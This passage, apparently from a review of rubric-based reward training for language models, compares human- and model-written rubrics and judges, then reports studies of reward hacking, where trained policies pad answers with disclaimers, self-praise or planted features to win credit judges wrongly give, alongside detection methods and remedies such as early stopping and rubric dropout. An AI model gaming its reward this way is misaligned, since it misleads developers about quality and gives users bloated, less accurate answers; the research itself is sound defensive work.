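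The effect was greatest on safety prompts. With three kinds of self-written rubric, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly on only 25% to 29% of them, compared with about 90% using the human rubric. One user asked for a lurid description of a real celebrity's body. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the model-written one requires sensory detail. This supports the earlier explanation that the checklist scored low on safety in RewardBench because a refusal fails a list of what the user asked for.

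Human criteria are also open to dispute. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the missing information and avoid calculating a specific figure from guesses. The rejected response assumed a rate of 3% and gave a figure. Many users would prefer a figure with a clearly stated assumption to a question, but the rubric would penalize a response that gave such a figure.

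### Why some judges scored below chance

A judge that guesses would be right half the time, but DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini did worse than that without a rubric. The way Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs helps to explain this. They kept a pair if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The instruction was complex, with several stated or implied requirements.
- The worse response looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
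- Judge models made at least two different kinds of reasoning error when they evaluated the pair.

Judges usually prefer longer, neater responses, and a judge with this preference will score below chance on pairs where the worse response is the longer and neater one. Selecting pairs on which judges make reasoning errors lowers scores even more directly, because it keeps the pairs that are hardest for judges.

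The selection probably also widens the gap between human and model rubrics. A model that misunderstands an instruction when judging is likely to misunderstand it again when writing the criteria. An ordinary sample would contain more pairs that any sensible rubric ranks correctly, so human criteria would help less. The 26-point gap is good evidence that generators fail on difficult prompts, but it is too high an estimate for typical ones.

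All the generated rubrics in the three-way comparison also came from the instruction alone. The comparison doesn't cover generators that receive a reference answer or sample responses, which did better in earlier experiments.

### The same generator, the same prompt

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, provide evidence about stability, although they designed their experiment for another purpose. They took 5,000 response pairs and had a small model write 16 rubrics for each. They then measured how each rubric changed the preference of a judge, which was the same model in another role. Let $c$ stand for the prompt and the two responses, $l$ for the better response and $\bar{l}$ for the worse one. With rubric $r$, the judge's margin is

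$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid c, r) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c, r)$$

The margin is positive when the judge favors the better response. Let $m(r)$ be the margin with rubric $r$ and $m_\emptyset$ the margin without a rubric. A rubric is helpful when $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$, meaning that the judge favors the better response and does so by a larger margin than it would without the rubric. A rubric is misleading when $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$, meaning that the judge favors the worse response and the margin is lower than it would be without the rubric.

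With Tulu3-8B, 4,903 of the 5,000 pairs had at least one helpful and one misleading rubric among the 16, compared with 4,648 with Qwen3-8B. So with either model, rubrics from the same generator could lead the same judge to either verdict on more than 90% of pairs.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for larger models. Both models were small, the sampling settings encouraged variety, and a small judge's preference may shift with almost any change to its prompt. A few extreme results are also likely in 16 attempts. But developers often generate a single rubric for each prompt and use it throughout training, so they would not see how much another attempt might have differed.

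Combining many rubrics did not help on RubricBench, though it should have if these differences were the main problem, because random errors would partly cancel out. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed between about 56.7% and 57.5%. Having the model revise its rubric also made little difference. With two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%. The model's rubrics seem to share the same omissions, so sampling more of them would not supply the missing criteria.

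### Different criteria, similar rankings

Model-written rubrics look much better in *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 282 questions from patients and caregivers who contacted a pancreatic cancer helpline. Oncology fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, wrote 3,130 criteria for the questions, and a model helped to polish and merge their drafts. GPT-5 then wrote a second set of rubrics, using the same guidelines and sample responses as the fellows.

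Zhao and colleagues scored 22 models with both sets of rubrics. Scores averaged 17.9 points higher with GPT-5's rubrics, so its criteria were much easier to meet. Yet 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking.

GRPO depends only on the differences between rollouts' rewards, so if a rubric raised every reward by the same 17.9 points, the increase would cancel out. But lenient rubrics also leave less room to distinguish good responses from better ones. Grok-4 scored 80.4% with the fellows' rubrics and 95.2% with GPT-5's, which is less than five points below the maximum.

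The ranking also benefits from averaging over many questions. A standard result about tests shows how much this can matter. Suppose two rubrics have $k$ criteria each and none in common. If the correlation between the scores on any two criteria is $\rho$, and all criteria vary equally, the correlation between the two total scores is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, two rubrics with ten criteria each correlate at about 0.53, while two sets of 3,000 criteria correlate above 0.99. Treating the correlations as equal is a simplification, but it shows how two benchmarks can agree almost perfectly about which model is best while their rubrics for a single question often disagree. GRPO compares responses from one policy to one question, so it doesn't benefit from averaging over a whole benchmark.

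Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found a similar difference for research reports on computer science. In the benchmark they studied, a model proposes points that a good report should cover, and the pipeline pools and merges them into rubrics with no human input. To validate these rubrics, they had experts compare them with human-written ones. The benchmark's overall score, a quarter of which comes from the rubric, had a rank correlation of 0.40 with experts' preferences among systems, but only 0.25 with their preferences among individual reports. The experts agreed just 55% of the time, so some of the mismatch reflects differences of opinion about what makes a report good.

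The formula gives high agreement between rubrics with different criteria only if $\rho$ is positive, meaning that a response that does well on one criterion tends to do well on others. A knowledgeable answer about cancer treatment, for example, will usually satisfy two different lists of sensible criteria. But RubricBench favors pairs in which good qualities conflict, such as a plain, correct response and an impressive but wrong one. A rubric that checks substance and one that mostly checks completeness and presentation can rank such a pair in opposite orders.

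### How far the criteria differ in medicine

Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, write a rubric for each of 300 HealthBench conversations. Another model then rated how similar the criteria were to the physicians' own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.52 when Qwen3-14B saw only the conversation, and 0.57 when it also saw the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations. The second method, which gives *RubricRAG* its name, produced criteria that were more specific but also more repetitive.

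Dhole and Agichtein then scored the same physician-written responses with both the physicians' rubrics and the generated ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when the rubrics were generated from the conversation alone and 0.55 when the retrieved examples were included.

The childbirth example suggests that part of the mismatch comes from how the criteria are worded rather than from their medical content. The rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote from the conversation alone has five criteria with negative points, and all five describe good behavior. One deducts two points from a response that "avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment". The positive criteria are worth 17 points and the negative ones −17, so a response that meets every criterion scores 0. Rubrics like this would explain why the physicians' responses averaged −0.035 with the generated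 rubrics, compared with 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics. Some of the generated pitfalls in *Rubrics as Rewards* have the same error, which a developer can fix by rewording the criteria.

Other differences concern medicine. The physicians' rubric gives points for telling the woman what to do if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby, and deducts ten for recommending maneuvers that a person in labor can't perform on herself. The model's rubric has nothing so specific. However, the physicians' rubric isn't fully consistent, since it gives seven points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labor but deducts ten for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

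Even a careful expert can't list every possible mistake in advance. Zhao and colleagues' rubrics often missed factual errors, so they added a separate check for them. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B described the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of all 22 models but made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models.

A rubric with such gaps can still be useful in training. In the HealthBench experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, having a rubric mattered more than which model wrote it. Results ranged from 31.1% to 34.2% across the six models that wrote rubrics without reference answers. One reason could be that training teaches general habits, such as asking for missing details or recommending urgent care, which many different rubrics would encourage. However, most of the policies came from one small model, and a stronger policy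 may need criteria that make finer distinctions.

### A judge that can reject the rubric

Because low-quality rubrics are hard to avoid, Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to recognize them. They first measured how much such rubrics reduce a judge's accuracy. GPT-5 rated five rubrics for each of a set of difficult response pairs, and the researchers kept 300 pairs that had both a high-rated and a low-rated rubric. A judge based on Qwen3-8B chose correctly 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a high-rated one and 49.3% with a low-rated one. GPT-5's ratings partly reflected how well a rubric separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so some of this difference follows from how the researchers defined quality.

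Training uses the most helpful and the most misleading of the 16 rubrics for each pair. DPO trains the generator to write rubrics more like the helpful one. GRPO rewards the judge for choosing the better response and for correctly labeling the rubric as helpful or misleading. When the trained judge labels a rubric misleading, it evaluates the pair again without that rubric.

With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 78.5% accuracy on four tests of choosing the better response. A judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics averaged 74.7%, and the same judge with rubrics from the much larger Qwen3-32B averaged 78.4%. With Tulu3-8B, the method raised accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3%, well below the 70.4% reached with rubrics from the larger model.

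The trained judge was also less sensitive to bad rubrics. When the share of low-rated rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's score fell from 73% to 52%, while the C2 judge's fell from 76% to 70%. Policies trained with DPO on the C2 judge's choices also did better. Their length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 40.9%, compared with 38.2% when the judge had no rubrics. For Tulu3-8B, the figures were 25.0% and 19.0%.

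A judge that rejects a rubric still lacks the missing criterion and must rely on its own judgment, which was often no better than guessing on RubricBench. The weaker Tulu3 judge also seems to have rejected some useful rubrics, since it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when 90% of the rubrics were good. The method compares two responses at a time, so a developer would have to adapt it to score a group of rollouts in GRPO.

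### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang and colleagues try to find the missing criteria. Their method, published in October 2026, treats the rubric as something to attack:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should meet every criterion but fail the task in some important way.
2. A judge checks that the response gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
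3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system accepts the revision if the response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria are still intact.
5. The process runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

In the France example, the repaired rubric gains a check that would catch the claim about Asia.

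On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines criteria by comparing strong responses. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote all of these rubrics, and the same judge applied them. Longer rubrics can't explain the improvement, because the average number of criteria barely changed, going from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark.

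The attack seems to need both a deliberate defect and a written response that contains it. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote a response that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. On a set of difficult chat prompts, repairs based only on descriptions of unconfirmed defects reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, probably because they added criteria that good responses failed.

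The advantage was sometimes smaller for generators that were already good. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the repairs raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% for GLM-5.1.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts. Across five measures, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations of policy and measure. With the repaired rubrics, Qwen3-4B's style-adjusted score on Arena-Hard rose from 72.0 to 75.6, compared with 72.5 for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Some of the leads over the next-best method were under one point, and GPT-4.1 judged every test, so the size of the benefit is less certain than the count suggests.

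The attacks are designed to find bad responses that pass, so they are suited to improving coverage and discrimination. Because nothing in the process searches for good responses that fail, an invalid criterion that only makes the rubric harder to satisfy, such as the one requiring JSqlParser, could survive every round.

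## How models exploit rubrics, and what reduces it

A flaw in a judge or a rubric does more damage in training than in testing. If a criterion requires a drug's dose but the judge accepts an answer that only names the drug, the mistake raises one test score. In training, the same mistake rewards that answer, so the policy learns to name drugs without giving doses.

A policy can raise its reward without improving if the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits something that matters. A better judge reduces the first problem but not the second, because it still scores only the criteria in the rubric.

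### One judge for training, three for checking

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment that separates the two failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts in medicine and science, with rubrics from RubricHub and a weighted sum as the reward. In each subject, they trained two policies that differed only in their judge, which was GPT-4o-mini for one and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B for the other.

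Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded responses from different stages of training. Any disagreement between this panel and the training judge when both use the same rubric comes from the judging. If the panel reaches a different verdict when it compares responses without a rubric, the rubric is the likely cause.

On responses from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. It usually erred by giving credit wrongly, which it did on 10.3% of all criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science.

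The panel makes mistakes too, and it may be wrong when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of responses that human experts had graded, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel's members all matched the experts about equally well, with F1 scores between 79 and 82. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

To measure the first failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it at the later checkpoint but did not at the earlier one. The credit is incorrect if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the incorrect share of the newly credited weight:

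$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. Here $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and every member of the panel rejects the weight-3 criterion and one of the weight-1 criteria. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. If one panel member had accepted the weight-3 criterion, the rate would be 10%.

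With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A larger policy did not help. In repeats of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

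Some of this is not learned behavior. Responses to the same prompt vary by chance, so some verdicts change between checkpoints even if the policy doesn't. If the judge is lenient, many of the new credits will be mistakes from the start. The share of new credits that are mistakes can also rise because real improvement has stopped, so fewer new credits are correct.

The rewards are clearer evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that judge's reward kept rising to the end. The reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, which doesn't match its own table). With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score at step 450 was 31.6. Training with the weaker judge still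 improved the model, but the HealthBench score peaked before the halfway point.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort all 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs into three kinds of error. One medical criterion can illustrate all three. It requires the response to say that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The example responses here are invented.

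- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0% of cases).** The response says that plasma grows more than red cell mass but not that this dilutes the blood.
- **Implied content treated as stated (34.6%).** The response says only that the blood becomes more dilute, and the judge infers the reason.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response says that blood volume increases in pregnancy, which is on the right topic but is a different claim.

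GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The most common error, giving credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion, made up about a third of the errors. Splitting such criteria into separate items should remove many of these errors without a new judge, though the experiment didn't test this.

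### Which biases a policy finds

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a policy has exploited or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting one known bias at a time. Their reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

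where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the response and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5. The four features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. Because the researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, they could see when the bonus began to rise without the rubric score.

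They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the planted format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced those features by itself, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the policy sometimes produces.

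The table shows the six runs. The odds ratio compares how often successful and unsuccessful responses contained the feature during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. The onset is the step at which both the bonus and the feature had become common. The last column gives the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others.

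| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
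| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

On each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded was more common in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces the feature along with the good response, so the policy produces it and receives the bonus more often. Six runs of one small model can't establish a general rule, but the order stayed the same when they changed the size of the bonus.

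Self-praise took the longest to appear, so a developer who tested a judge with a 400-step trial run would have seen no sign of it. It also did the most damage. On both datasets, the policy ended up scoring well below the untrained model, which scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

How quickly hacking spreads after the onset depends on how easily the policy can produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% for the format. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly in training. The share of high-scoring responses with the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

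Evaluation with another model judge may not reveal the damage. The VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bias scored almost 10 points lower on IFBench than the policy trained without it, but 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also rewarded the policy's new habits.

### A better rubric score and a worse response

These are all failures of judging. To test whether a good judge is enough, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

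In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings on the RubricHub prompts and on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | RubricHub: untrained | RubricHub: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
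| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Training made the responses more complete but worse in most other ways, and on RubricHub prompts they became almost three times as long. One possible reason is that the rubrics gave most of their weight to presence-based criteria, which a response meets by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a reminder to see a doctor. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require a response to avoid something, such as a false statement or an invented detail, carried 8.6%.

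With these weights, a response could fail every absence-based criterion and lose less than a tenth of the reward on average. Adding material rarely lowers the reward and may satisfy another item. The researchers also note that it is much easier to list what a response should contain than all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

The policy changed as this explanation predicts. It satisfied 42.5% of presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%, while the share of absence-based criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. When the researchers followed each prompt through training, longer responses tended to satisfy more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to absence-based ones.

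Training with a better judge still helped. Without using a rubric, GPT-5.4 rated the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge 2.26 points below the untrained model overall, and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B 0.95 points below. In science, the drop shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. But in all four runs, GPT-5.4 preferred the untrained model more often than the trained one.

### Which verdict to trust

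The panel's rubric-based verdict is weak evidence of overall quality. The policy had trained on thousands of similar rubrics, so a higher score mainly shows that the training worked.

The same policy's score on HealthBench rose by about 10 points. This gain is harder to dismiss, because physicians wrote the criteria and the policy never trained on them. But HealthBench also puts most of its weight on presence-based criteria (76.1%, against 22.5% for absence-based ones), and almost all of the improvement came from them. The policy satisfied 40.6% of the presence-based criteria before training and 49.3% after, while it satisfied about 71% of the absence-based criteria both times. The results therefore confirm that the policy covers more of what physicians want to see, but they are a weak test of whether the additions are worth reading.

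The rubric-free verdict depends on how the researchers instructed the judges. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This closely describes the trained policy's weakness, so it probably gave the untrained model more wins. But model judges usually favor longer responses, and the instruction may only have corrected for that.

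The correctness ratings are also easy to misread because they depend on the number of errors, not the error rate. On the judges' scale, 5 means one or two minor errors and 3 means three or four, so a response three times as long will score lower even if the same proportion of its claims is wrong. Length may explain most of the lower ratings, because responses that satisfied more presence-based criteria had more incorrect claims but not a higher error rate. The extra errors still matter to a patient, who can't tell which claims to ignore.

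The trained model's responses are more complete under both verdicts, which differ on whether the extra coverage justifies the length and additional mistakes. It probably doesn't on the RubricHub prompts. Relevance drops sharply, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on RubricHub's medical rubrics with a weighted sum also led to worse decisions for the user, as measured by physicians' criteria. But the size of the problem varies between prompt sets, so 78.4% should not be treated as a general estimate. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the untrained model on 82% of RubricHub prompts but only 57% of HealthBench prompts.

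Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, so their results don't show how much another run would differ. Models made all the comparisons between trained and untrained responses. The link between presence-based criteria and worse responses is a correlation, and showing that the criteria cause the worse responses would require changing the balance of the weights and training again.

### Stopping before the policy gets worse

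The simplest remedy is to stop training in time. The training judge's reward doesn't reveal when, because it keeps rising, and grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's own prompt and sample ten responses.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response with the rubric in the prompt.
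3. Calculate it again for the same responses without the rubric.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over responses and prompts.

If the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means that the policy, given only the user's prompt, has learned to write much as it would with the rubric. This is a useful target because the policy follows a visible rubric well. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel gave responses written with the rubric in the prompt at least 0.75 throughout, about twice the policy's highest score without it.

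In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that was around the middle of training. Stopping there had only a modest benefit. The panel's reward was higher at step 250 than at step 450 by 1.9 points in the medical run and 0.5 points in the science run.

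The gap helps only with the first failure. It compares the policy with a version of itself that tries to satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect that the rubric rewards the wrong things. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving to the end, although the responses had become worse according to the rubric-free judges.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs instead. It reads prompts, responses, rubrics and scores, compares early and late checkpoints, proposes a shortcut the policy might be using, and searches for the step where that shortcut became common. Across six runs, the best version's estimates of when hacking began were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in the format run, where hacking spread slowly. General coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately detected nothing in three of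 the six runs, because a response that praises itself may look normal until someone compares it with earlier ones. These figures don't measure false alarms, since all six runs contained hacking. Because the agent reads the responses, it could in principle also notice padding that a rubric ignores, but the experiment tested it only on planted judge biases.

### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random selection of criteria, usually 30% or 50%, each time it computes the reward, while always keeping at least three. All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection so that GRPO can compare them fairly, and the selection changes at each step. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

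The expected benefit comes from noise. Let $f$ be the fraction dropped, $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ the difference between a response's verdict on that criterion and the group's average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's lead over its group is $\sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion is dropped independently, the average lead shrinks by a factor of $1-f$, which the division by the standard deviation largely cancels. The variance that dropout adds is

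$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, the first because of one criterion with weight 4 and the second because of four criteria with weight 1 (taking each $\delta_k$ to be 1). If each criterion is dropped independently with probability 1/2, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. The model then learns more slowly from a lead on a single criterion than from a broad improvement.

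Dropout affects important criteria and shortcuts alike. In the sodium bicarbonate question, the right dose was a single criterion, as the shortcut was, so dropout would make its reward just as noisy. Yang and colleagues mention that a developer could exempt criteria that must always count, but they didn't test this.

Qwen3 models were trained on RubricHub rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded them on benchmarks with different prompts and rubrics: HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores between training steps 400 and 600.

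| Policy size | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped most in science, where the 8-billion-parameter policy trained without it eventually filled its responses with repeated headers and placeholder lists until they reached the length limit. Dropping half the criteria also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted but the stronger judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine.

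The gains in medical scores are less certain. The largest, 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy, comes from one of two runs with the same settings. The other run scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. Every other setting in the table had only one run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5 around step 200, 10 points above the average late in training with dropout. Stopping near that peak would therefore give a better result than using dropout and continuing to train. Combining dropout with early stopping might be slightly better still, since the peak with dropout was 69.8.

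Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than dropping none, presumably because the remaining criteria covered too little. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the rollouts disagreed. This scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. They suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit the criteria on which rollouts disagree.

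Random selection works less well when two criteria nearly duplicate each other, because one often stays when the other is dropped. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. One medical rubric, for example, has three such criteria, all about the age after which an elbow injury becomes rare. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two subjects and three model sizes, but the 2.8 again comes from the medical setting with two runs. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout was 1.1 points better.

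Rubric Dropout mainly addresses the judge's errors, by making them a less dependable source of reward. It can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, and if a rubric has only one or two absence-based criteria, dropout will sometimes remove them.

### Adding criteria during training

Only new or better criteria can repair an omission. RubricArmor searches for omissions before training begins, but a policy may develop unexpected faults later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria during training. In one of its examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and a criterion requires the response to mention limewater turning milky. Two responses mention it and get full marks, although one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant detail about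 solubility in acid.

At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. The current policy and a comparison model each write eight responses to the prompt. The comparison model is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step.
2. A model (o3-mini) compares the responses in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns those differences into weighted criteria, with instructions to separate helpful responses from those that game the system.
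4. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the original rubric for that step's reward.

Rezaei and colleagues support this with a mathematical bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed criteria and some missing ones, the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. The result assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the new criteria belong in the true reward. Extra criteria from o3-mini may not meet the second assumption.

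They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics with and without the additions. The table shows results for everyday prompts. The rubric score uses only human-written criteria, while the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard judges have no rubric.

| Training rubric | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
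| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (untrained policy) | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human-written rubrics alone raised the AlpacaEval score by 16.4 points, but the gain vanished after adjusting for length. This is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' findings, except that here judges without a rubric didn't prefer the untrained model. Compared with human-written rubrics alone, adding criteria from pairs of responses improved every score. Adding criteria from single responses improved every score except Arena-Hard, which fell by 1.3 points. A fixed set of universal requirements raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score and Arena-Hard but lowered the other two scores. But most of the extra AlpacaEval gain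 from pairs also came from length. The improvements of 7.6 and 8.6 points over human-written rubrics alone shrank to 3.5 and 2.4 after the adjustment.

Comparing pairs can reveal a fault only if one response has it and the other doesn't. If responses grow a little longer at every step, those from the current and previous policies will be almost the same length, whereas a comparison with the untrained policy would show the change. The version that used the untrained policy scored slightly higher after the length adjustment, but the difference is too small to prove this.

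*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing criteria to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes criteria for each question from search results. During training, it reads all the rollouts for a question and the sources retrieved in them. It then adds positive criteria that reward strengths or new information missing from the rubric, and negative criteria that penalize bad habits in the rollouts. For example, a negative criterion can penalize copying text word for word from sources, which can raise a policy's citation score.

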